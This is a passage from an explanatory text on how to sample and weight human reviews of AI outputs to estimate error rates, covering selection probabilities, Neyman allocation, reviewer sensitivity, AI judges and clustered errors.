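A team can give some outputs a higher chance of review than others and still estimate the error rate of the whole batch, as long as it assigns every output a nonzero selection probability before the review and records it. The same 500 reviews can then guard against errors in high-stakes outputs, catch extra errors on tasks that look hard, and measure how often the system is wrong.

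### Weighting errors by selection probability

The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, corrects for unequal selection. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let πᵢ be its selection probability. The estimated number of errors in the batch is

Σ (over the checked outputs) yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

A wrong output with a 5% chance of selection counts as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 errors when a reviewer finds it. It is selected 5% of the time, so it contributes 1 error on average. The same holds for every wrong output, so the estimate is right on average regardless of which outputs are wrong.

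As with past review records, weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being selected. Leipus (2026) notes in a master's thesis, *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, that when platforms over-sample suspicious items, the unweighted share of harmful items in the sample can differ from the true share by orders of magnitude.

In the worked case, the team could check all 200 high-stakes outputs and divide the other 300 checks equally between the remaining hard-looking and easy-looking outputs:

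| Group | Outputs | Checks | Selection probability | Errors that one found error stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 200 | 200 | 100% | 1 |
| Other hard-looking | 1,960 | 150 | 7.7% | About 13 |
| Other easy-looking | 7,840 | 150 | 1.9% | About 52 |

Suppose reviewers find 2 errors in the first group, 6 in the second and 1 in the third. Nine of the 500 checked outputs (1.8%) are wrong, but this figure gives far too much weight to hard-looking tasks. The weighted estimate is 2 × 1 + 6 × 13.07 + 1 × 52.27, or about 133 errors, which is 1.3% of the batch. Without the one error on an easy-looking output, the estimate would be about 80 errors, or 0.8%.

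The estimate is therefore right on average but varies a lot from month to month. In version A, the 150 easy-looking outputs contain no errors in about 69% of months. The estimate tends to be too low in those months and too high in the others. Even when the 150 contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate of easy-looking outputs is still about 2%.

### How to divide the checks

A proportional split would assign 60 of the 300 checks to hard-looking outputs and 240 to easy-looking ones. Each error found in either group would then stand for about 33 errors. The table compares this split with two others and with a uniform sample of 500. Each cell gives the average number of errors caught, followed by the standard error of the estimated error rate, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate of 1%.

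| Checks | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample of 500 | 5.0; 0.43 points | 5.0; 0.43 points | 5.0; 0.43 points |
| 200 high-stakes, 150 hard, 150 easy | 8.4; 0.44 points | 6.1; 0.59 points | 5.0; 0.65 points |
| 200 high-stakes, 100 hard, 200 easy | 6.5; 0.46 points | 5.5; 0.54 points | 5.0; 0.58 points |
| 200 high-stakes, 60 hard, 240 easy | 5.0; 0.55 points | 5.0; 0.55 points | 5.0; 0.55 points |

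In version A, the equal split catches more errors than the uniform sample, covers every high-stakes output instead of about 10, and estimates the error rate almost as precisely. In versions B and C, the mixed designs are less precise than the uniform sample because they use 200 checks on only 2% of the batch. Those checks are worthwhile for preventing harm but contribute little to the estimate.

The best split for estimating the overall rate comes from *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. If group h contains N_h outputs, it gets

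n_h = n × N_h × S_h ÷ Σ (over all groups) N_k × S_k

of the n checks. S_h is the standard deviation within the group, which for an error rate p is √(p × (1 − p)). In version A, it is 0.196 for hard-looking outputs and 0.050 for easy-looking ones. Multiplying by the group sizes gives about 384 and 392, so the best split of 300 checks is 149 hard-looking and 151 easy-looking outputs.

About half the checks should go to easy-looking outputs, even though hard-looking ones are wrong 16 times as often. When errors are rare, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the error rate, so it is only four times as large for hard-looking outputs. There are four times as many easy-looking outputs, which cancels out that difference. A team that only wanted to catch errors in version A would instead send all 300 checks to hard-looking outputs.

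Neyman allocation assigns 213 of the 300 checks to easy-looking outputs in version B and 240 in version C. The team doesn't know which version is true, so it can't calculate the best split. However, a split of 100 and 200 has a standard error within about 6% of the best possible in all three versions, and it catches more errors than the proportional split in versions A and B.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, credit Neyman with discovering that an efficient sample need not be a miniature of the population. They extend his rule to several estimates that differ in importance and cost. The number of responses for each estimate should be proportional to √(w × A ÷ c), where w is the estimate's importance, A is its remaining variance per response and c is the cost of a response.

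Review time matters less for estimating than for catching errors because of the square root. If hard-looking outputs take three times as long to check, reviewers catch a third as many errors per hour in that group, but Neyman allocation divides the group's share only by √3, or about 1.7. With that adjustment, 36% of the checks in version A should still go to hard-looking outputs.

The best way to divide the checks also depends on the purpose of the estimate. A manager who wants to know each group's error rate, and cares equally about the precision of both, should ignore the group sizes. In version A, with equal review times, about 80% of the checks would then go to hard-looking outputs.

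### Groups based on the model's confidence

Teams can group outputs by anything they know before the review, including the model's stated confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested grouping by confidence on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Each model answered the questions and rated its chance of being right from 1 to 100. The researchers sorted the answers into up to five groups by confidence, drew a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size.

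They already knew the right answers, so they could repeat the audit 5,000 times for each budget and compare the estimates with the truth. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. With 200 checks, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate was:

| Allocation among the confidence groups | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 points |
| Proportional | 2.46 points |
| Neyman, using the true error rates | 2.41 points |

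The equal allocation, which Choi and colleagues call "uniform", is very different from uniform sampling. GPT-5.5 expressed high confidence in most of its answers, so equal allocation put many of the checks in groups that contained few answers. By the standard formula, a uniform random sample of 200 answers, which ignores confidence, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation was much less precise, equivalent to only about 75 uniform checks. Proportional allocation was somewhat more precise than uniform sampling, which would have needed about 250 checks to match it.

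The models' confidence was often far too high, but this did not bias the estimates, because confidence only determined which group an answer belonged to. The audit estimated each group's accuracy from a random sample. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, grouping by it would have added no precision, but proportional allocation would still have given a valid estimate. The same applies when answers are grouped by apparent difficulty.

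GPT-5.5 was wrong on almost 20% of these questions, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for rare errors. Knowing the true error rates reduced the typical error by only 0.05 points compared with proportional allocation. The gain could be larger in a batch like version A. If the team split all 500 checks between hard-looking and easy-looking outputs, reserving none for high-stakes outputs, Neyman allocation would cut the standard error there from 0.43 to 0.34 points. In version B, the reduction would be only about 0.01 points.

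Proportional allocation is the cautious choice for estimation as well as for finding failures. Choi and colleagues point out that, among fixed ways of dividing checks between groups, it gives the tightest general limit on the chance that the estimate is far off, whatever the error rates are.

### Tax audits that collect money and estimate a total

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns to recover unpaid tax and others to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. For the estimate, it draws a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. It selects other returns because they look likely to understate the tax due, and it leaves those audits out of the estimate.

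Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both find underreported tax and estimate how much there is across the population. They used returns from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, for which the underreported tax was already known. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000.

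*Adaptive bin sampling* first predicts how much money an audit of each tax return would recover, then groups returns with similar predictions. It picks a group at random, with higher chances for groups with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random within that group. A setting controls how strongly the method favours returns with higher predictions. Because each return's selection probability is known, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator can correct for the targeting.

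The table compares this method with three others. Bias is the average percentage by which the estimate missed the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of these percentages across 20 runs.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only, with a model estimating the rest | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted amounts, with an estimate from a small random sample | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
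| Adaptive bin sampling (a lower-variance setting) | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random sample only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Pure targeting recovered the most money, but its estimates were consistently wrong, and their small spread would make them look reliable to anyone who didn't know the true figure. Adaptive bin sampling recovered 93% as much with almost no bias. Its estimates were also more precise than those from a small separate random sample, because every audit contributed to them.

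The estimates still had about 1.7 times the spread of those from a fully random sample, so 600 mixed audits gave roughly the precision of 215 random ones. But the mixed audits recovered 3.2 times as much tax. An AI team that favours hard-looking outputs makes a similar trade-off, though its gain will probably be smaller, because the tax model had 500 pieces of information about each return and errors were common. Nearly half of the randomly chosen audits led to a correction of at least $200.

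### Adding predictions from an automatic judge

Checked outputs need not be the only source of information. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses a model's predictions for all the outputs and corrects them with a sample of human checks. If fᵢ is 1 when an automatic judge flags output i as wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of errors is

Σ (over all outputs) fᵢ + Σ (over the checked outputs) (yᵢ − fᵢ) ÷ πᵢ

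The first sum counts the judge's flags. The second estimates how far that count is from the true number of errors. If the judge flags nothing, the formula reduces to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

Suppose the judge flags 90 outputs in the worked case, 80 of them correctly. It is wrong about 30 outputs in total, because it flags 10 that are right and misses 20 that are wrong. With 500 uniform checks, using the judge lowers the standard error from 0.43 to 0.24 points. But if the judge flags 300 outputs, still only 80 of them correctly, it is wrong about 240, and the standard error rises to about 0.67 points. When errors are rare, using a judge that wrongly flags many outputs can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the judge.

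A later version of the method avoids this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used it in two surveys where a language model predicted people's answers. The best weight was zero, meaning the predictions didn't help, for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in the other.

The researchers then trained a second model on past surveys to predict which new questions would need more human responses. Allocating respondents according to these forecasts and using the adjusted predictions reduced the mean squared error by about 11% in both surveys, compared with giving every question the same number of respondents and using human answers alone. Most of the gain came from the allocation. Mistakes in predicting which questions were difficult made the estimates less precise but did not invalidate them.

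Two related methods also determine where to put the human checks. According to Choi and colleagues, stratified prediction-powered inference combines this correction with separate samples from groups that differ in the quality of their automatic labels. *Active testing* selects test items one at a time to measure a fixed model's performance precisely with few labels.

### Very small selection probabilities

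A selection probability above zero can still be too small to be useful. Suppose the team checks all 200 high-stakes outputs, 295 other hard-looking ones and only 5 other easy-looking ones. Each error found among those 5 would count as 1,568 errors in the estimate. In version A, the estimate would be around 80 errors in most months, but about once in 80 months it would jump to more than 1,600. It would be right on average, but its standard error would be about 1.8 points, four times that of the equal split.

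Targeting checks with a poor guide to errors can make estimates less precise than uniform sampling would, without anyone noticing. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. A model trained on few examples predicted people's answers, and the method favoured people whose predictions seemed least certain. The estimates were less precise than with uniform sampling and much more variable, because some people had extreme selection probabilities.

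Their solution is to mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones:

π = (1 − ρ) × π targeted + ρ × π uniform

The mixing weight ρ ranges from 0 for full targeting to 1 for uniform sampling. Suppose an easy-looking output has a 0.1% chance of selection under targeting and a 5% chance under uniform sampling. With ρ = 0.5, its chance is 2.55%, so an error found in it counts as about 39 errors in the estimate, compared with 1,000 under full targeting.

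Li and colleagues choose ρ to minimise the expected variance while allowing for mistakes in predicting where the errors are. With enough data and a good estimate of the best ρ, the mixture is at least as precise as either method alone. In the approval survey, it outperformed both. A team with five errors a month has too little data to tune ρ finely and could choose a value such as 0.5.

Henderson and colleagues set a minimum chance of selection for each group of tax returns for the same reason. A minimum leaves fewer checks for targeting. Giving each of the 9,800 ordinary outputs at least a 2% chance of selection requires 196 of the 300 checks, which leaves 104 to target. Each error found would then count as at most 50 errors in the estimate.

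### Changing the plan during the review

The weights are also wrong if the actual selection probabilities differ from the recorded ones. This easily happens when reviewers respond to what they find. A reviewer who discovers a wrong price may check five similar replies and find two more. Counting each of those two as 52 errors would greatly inflate the estimate, because the reviewer did not find them by random selection. The simplest solution is to correct such errors but leave the extra checks out of the calculation.

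Stopping when a result appears can cause an even larger bias. Suppose that in version A the team plans 150 checks on easy-looking outputs but stops at the first error. It estimates the error rate as one divided by the number of checks made, or zero if it finds no errors. Over many months, this estimate averages about 1.3%, roughly five times the true rate of 0.25%. An error on the second check, for example, gives an estimate of 50%, and the team never makes the later checks that would have lowered it.

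A team can let early results guide later checks if it accounts for this in the calculation. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage plan that checks 10 answers in each group and uses the results to divide the remaining checks by Neyman's rule. Simply averaging all the answers from both stages could introduce bias. Instead, if a group has N answers and the first stage checked m of them, the estimated number of errors in the group is

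errors found in the first stage + (N − m) × error rate in the second-stage sample

Each error found in the first stage counts once, and the second sample represents only the answers that the first stage left unchecked. This removes the bias, but ten checks per group are too few when errors are rare. In version A, the first stage would find no errors in either group about 65% of the time. The second stage would then divide its checks almost in proportion to group size, as if difficulty made no difference.

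Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that updates the selection probabilities as items arrive. Several language models first judge each item. The method then uses those judgments and all earlier human labels to estimate how uncertain the item's human label is, and gives uncertain items a higher chance of a human check. This probability has a fixed minimum and can depend on anything already known, but not on the item's own unseen label. A random draw then decides whether a person checks the item.

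The method's intervals are "anytime-valid", which means that a 95% guarantee covers all of them together as the labels come in, so the team can look at the interval after every check and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary interval loses its guarantee if the team does this.

The method needed about 870 human labels to estimate, with an interval 10 points wide, how often a language model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers. The best competing method, based on the work of Li and colleagues, needed about 1,100. In a simulation that changed only how items were chosen, the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform selection. Choosing items the language models were uncertain about worked about as well as uniform selection, and choosing items they disagreed on worked markedly worse. Apparent uncertainty, like apparent difficulty, may therefore be a poor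 guide to where human checks are most informative.

The quantities Gao and colleagues estimated were all between 0.5 and 0.62. An interval 10 percentage points wide would be almost useless for an error rate near 1%, so the savings may be very different for rare errors. Their main lesson for this kind of review is that the team should set the selection probability before the draw and record it before anyone sees whether the output is right.

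### Keeping the selection unpredictable

People who know which outputs reviewers will check can take less care over the rest. Game theorists study this problem with *inspection games*, in which an inspector has too little time to check everything and the other side decides whether to break the rules. Suppose a supplier saves $1 on each output by using a cheaper model without permission, and loses $99 whenever a check exposes this. Cheating pays if the chance of a check is below 1%. If reviewers check only hard-looking outputs, the supplier can safely cheat on all the others. A minimum selection probability of 1.9% on easy-looking outputs removes the incentive, but only if the supplier can't predict which outputs will be selected. The team can announce the selection probabilities, but it should draw the sample only after the supplier has delivered the outputs.

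## Allowing for missed errors and errors that occur in groups

Even a well-drawn sample can be misleading if reviewers approve wrong outputs. Most of the earlier calculations assumed that this never happens. The bounds on a system's error rate also assumed that an error in one output doesn't make errors in others more likely. That assumption is wrong if a faulty template affects every output made from it.

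### How missed errors change the arithmetic

If a share p of outputs are wrong and a reviewer recognises a share s of the wrong ones, a random check finds an error with probability p × s. The chance that n checks find nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the zero-failure sample becomes

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ps)

| Reviewer sensitivity | Clean checks needed for a 1% bound | Errors found on average in 500 uniform checks of the worked case |
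|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 5 |
| 90% | 332 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 427 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 598 | 2.5 |
| 33% | About 900 | 1.7 |

For rare errors, this amounts to dividing by s. If 500 checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% with perfect reviewers and about 0.85% with reviewers who catch 70% of errors.

Acceptance plans also become more lenient when reviewers miss errors. The plan that checks 628 outputs and allows up to two errors accepts a batch with 1% errors only 5% of the time if reviewers catch every error. At 70% sensitivity, the same batch appears to have 0.7% errors, and the plan accepts it 18% of the time.

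If sensitivity is the same everywhere, it doesn't change comparisons between targeted and uniform checks, because it reduces the number of errors each method catches by the same factor. If sensitivity (s) differs between groups, a group's yield is e × s ÷ t instead of e ÷ t.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They study this *low-prevalence effect* with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. Misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sensitivity, meaning here the share of targets found, therefore fell from 93% to 70%. Later experiments found the effect with letters,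 mammograms and road hazards.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they leaned strongly towards answering that there was no target. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

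The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI outputs usually get little feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them. Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, link the misses to people's thoughts drifting from the search.

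Reading a summary is a different task from searching an image, so these experiments do not show how much sensitivity would fall in a batch with 1% errors. They do show why it is risky to measure sensitivity on a test set in which half the outputs are wrong. A team that measured 93% on such a set would plan to accept a batch after 321 checks with no errors found, to support a 1% bound on the error rate. If the team's real sensitivity at low error rates were 70%, a batch with 1% errors would pass about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

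The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one attempt raised the share of rare targets that people found. It mixed in short bursts of searches where targets were frequent and gave feedback during those bursts, but it also increased false alarms. In the review of AI outputs, a false alarm leads to a second look, which is usually a smaller problem than a missed error.

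### How often reviewers catch errors in AI work

Recent measurements of how often reviewers miss errors vary widely. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

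In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones. The participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but they caught only 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores.

Errors were common in both studies, affecting 22% of the drafts and more than a quarter of the scores, so rarity can't explain the misses, but trust in the system might. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

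Reviewers sometimes do much better. In a check of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed it. The error was real rather than planted, but this is a single case.

Sensitivity can also change as workloads grow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024. Comments on other changes also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so AI assistance explains only part of the decline. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed errors, but a sensitivity estimate from two years ago may no longer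 be accurate.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A team can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into correct outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It needs a list of the inserted errors so that it can remove them before releasing the outputs and exclude them from the error rate.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%. But planting 100 errors in one month's reviews would make errors far more common than usual, which might make reviewers more alert. In the worked case, planting five a month would raise the error rate in the sample from 1% to about 2%, and the team would have 20 results after four months.

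Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones because the people who plant them need errors they can be sure about. Dong, Lin and Lee excluded 8 of 34 planted scores because a viewer could not verify them from the video or the experts had no clear consensus on them. Every planted score differed from the original by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so they would have seemed more careful in a test with larger errors.

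The kind of error also affects how easily reviewers find it. Planters tend to add mistakes, but real outputs may also leave things out. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions can be harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. AI reviewers seem to have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

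A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to see an error. In a very small test with five functions per experiment, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that broke conventions in fields such as insurance and aviation maintenance. AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of them, depending on how specialised the convention was.

A better source of test errors is the team's record of mistakes that customers reported after a review passed them. The team can return these to the queue unchanged, for reviewers who have not seen them. These errors are real, and at least one reviewer has already missed each one, so the measured sensitivity is more likely to be too low than too high.

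### Measuring sensitivity with second reviews

Two people can also check the same outputs separately. If the second reviewer finds 14 errors and the first found 10 of those, the first reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. This method uses real errors at their natural rate but needs many reviews. At an error rate of 1%, two reviewers with 70% sensitivity would each have to check about 2,000 outputs to produce these numbers, which is eight months of the budget in the worked case.

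The second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked an AI judge using a form that showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their answers towards that verdict.

The estimate also assumes that the two reviewers miss different errors. If both overlook the same subtle mistakes, the count omits them and sensitivity looks too high. In the study by Dong, Lin and Lee, one of the teaching videos placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system flagged it. A second reviewer with different expertise therefore gives a better test than one with the same training.

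### Whether reviewers miss more errors on easy-looking outputs

Uniform sampling is valuable partly because it reaches errors on outputs that look easy, but it loses some of that value if reviewers skim those outputs. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on hard-looking outputs and 50% on easy-looking ones. In version C of the worked case, where difficulty makes no difference, they would find on average 0.9 errors on hard-looking outputs and 2 on easy-looking ones in 500 uniform checks. The estimated lift would be about 1.6 instead of 1, and an elusion test would give an estimate of 40 errors among the easy-looking outputs instead of 80. The team would then have less reason to check easy-looking outputs, although the apparent difference in error rates came entirely from reviewers missing more errors on them.

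Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers who think that easy tasks rarely go wrong may want more evidence before they report an error, and so may miss more errors in those tasks. But easy tasks are often easy to check. In the human supervision study by Zhou and colleagues, people rarely accepted wrong answers to simple additions. None of the recent measurements of reviewers compares sensitivity on easy-looking and hard-looking AI outputs, so a team would have to test this itself by planting similar errors in both groups. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 17 planted errors per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between detection rates of 90% and 50%. Detecting a difference between 70% and 60% would take about 350 per group.

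If sensitivity differs between groups, the team should divide the errors found in each group by that group's sensitivity before calculating the lift. It can also require reviewers to open the source document for every output, including those that look obviously right.

### AI judges as reviewers

An AI judge can check all 10,000 outputs, but it also makes mistakes. Litvak's best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that its AI checker found 60% of 90 errors planted in AI research papers.

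To estimate an error rate from a judge's verdicts, a team has to correct for both kinds of mistake. Let A be the share of outputs that the judge accepts, r the share of right outputs that it accepts, and a the *false-acceptance rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The false-acceptance rate is 1 − s. If the true error rate is p, then

A = r × (1 − p) + a × p

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

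p = (r − A) ÷ (r − a)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in r and a.

The judge in the earlier example flags 300 of the 10,000 outputs, 80 of them correctly. It accepts 97.78% of the right outputs, 20% of the wrong ones and 97% overall. The correction gives (97.78% − 97%) ÷ (97.78% − 20%) = 1%, which is the true error rate.

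The team has to estimate r and a by comparing the judge's verdicts with human reviews, and small mistakes in r matter a great deal when errors are rare. An estimate of 98.5% for r would give a corrected error rate of 1.9%, but an estimate of 96.5% would give a rate below zero. Negative rates do occur in real audits. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's two accuracy figures for a film catalogue was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when r and a are close together, because the judge then barely distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones.

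A judge may therefore save no human work. If the team used its 500 reviews to estimate r and a for this judge, the corrected error rate would have a standard error of almost 0.9 points, compared with 0.43 points from counting the errors in those reviews directly. With a judge that flags only 90 outputs, 80 of them correctly, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is lower than the direct count's.

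Choi and colleagues, whose work on confidence groups appeared in the previous section, made this comparison for real models. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit of the same precision. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, would have needed about 31% fewer. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pair needed fewer labels than the direct audit.

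High accuracy did not make a judge useful. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time, because that is how often GPT-5.5 answered correctly. In the worked case, such a judge would be right 99% of the time but catch no errors.

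The comparison favored the judges because it left out the work of finding the wrong answers needed to measure their false-acceptance rate. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer has to check about 100 outputs to find each wrong answer. A team that uses the same judge for several systems can spread this work across them, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

The correction fails completely if the judge's flags never reach the people who count them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check did not use its notes or scores. This is one company's account of its own system. A team can guard against the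 same fault by following planted errors through to the final decision, instead of testing only whether the judge notices them.

Human reviewers also have values of r and a, and Choi and colleagues apply the same correction to them. In the worked case, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs would raise about 5 false alarms in 500 checks, as many as there are real errors in the sample. With so few flags, a second person can recheck them all.

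### Errors that share a cause

AI errors often have a common cause, such as a prompt, a template or a document format that the system misreads. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem only if it recurred, so all 30 problems that human reviewers identified in the ordering agent were of this kind.

The *within-group correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly errors cluster. It is 0 if errors fall independently and 1 if the outputs in each group are either all right or all wrong. If one output is wrong, the chance that another from its group is also wrong is

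p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, this is about 21%.

Suppose reviewers check m outputs from each group. The variance of a single output, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, is V = p × (1 − p). If errors were independent, the number of errors among m outputs would have variance m × V. With correlation, each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ × V, so the total is

m × V + m × (m − 1) × ρ × V = m × V × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

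The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. A sample has to grow by this factor to give the same precision as independent checks. If reviewers check 20 outputs per group and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so they need about 1,435 checks instead of 299.

The design effect adjusts the precision of an estimated rate exactly, but it is only a guide to how large a clean sample must be. For example, suppose 4.8% of groups come from faulty templates, a fifth of the outputs in those groups are wrong, and all other outputs are right. This gives an error rate of about 1% and a correlation of about 0.2. Sixty-two groups of 20, or 1,240 checks, would be enough.

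### Spreading checks across groups

The design effect depends on how many outputs reviewers check in each group, not on how many the group contains. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are answers about 500 documents, with 20 answers per document, and reviewers choose documents at random. Reading a document takes 10 minutes and checking each answer takes another 2:

| Answers checked per document | Design effect | Clean checks needed for a 1% bound | Documents read | Review time |
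|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 299 | 60 hours |
| 2 | 1.2 | 359 | 180 | 42 hours |
| 5 | 1.8 | 538 | 108 | 36 hours |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1,435 | 72 | 60 hours |

Sampling one answer per document requires the fewest checks, but sampling five takes the least time because reviewers read fewer documents. If having already read a document didn't make checking its answers faster, sampling one per document would be best.

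If reviewers catch 70% of errors and both corrections are applied, the team would need 427 clean checks with one answer per document and about 2,050 with 20 answers per document.

A uniform sample from the full list of outputs needs no adjustment for a design effect if the claim is only about this month's batch. When 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the chance of drawing none of them is the same whether they are scattered or come from a few documents. A claim about the system needs a slightly larger sample, since next month's documents may have different faults. The increase is small because a uniform sample seldom draws many answers from one document. In this example, the team would need about 340 uniform checks instead of 299.

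When the groups differ in size or the correlation is unknown, one can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for comments on 82 scientific papers. Each of its 10,000 repetitions draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, varies the judge's measured accuracy at random to reflect the uncertainty in that measurement, and applies Rogan and Gladen's correction. The spread of the results allows for both the judge's mistakes and the similarity of comments on the same paper.

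### What to do when a check finds an error

If errors cluster, reviewers who find a wrong output should next check those that share its document, template or prompt. With a correlation of 0.2, when one answer about a document is wrong, the other 19 contain about 4 errors on average, almost as many as 500 uniform checks find. The error rate among these related outputs also gives a rough estimate of ρ, which the team can improve by pooling results from several errors. As in any follow-up, these extra checks should not count towards the batch's estimated error rate.

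An output usually belongs to several groups at once, and the reviewer may not know which one matters. A wrong price could come from the document, the template or an outdated price list. The reviewer can check a small random sample from each group. If 14 sampled outputs from a group are all clean, the reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that affects a fifth or more of that group, provided they would have recognised the error. They are more likely to recognise it now that they know what to look for.

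Once the team finds the cause, it can correct the affected outputs together and repair the template or prompt. It should then keep sampling that group separately for a while. Several of the problems that Zhang and colleagues found in a later batch had returned after a repair.
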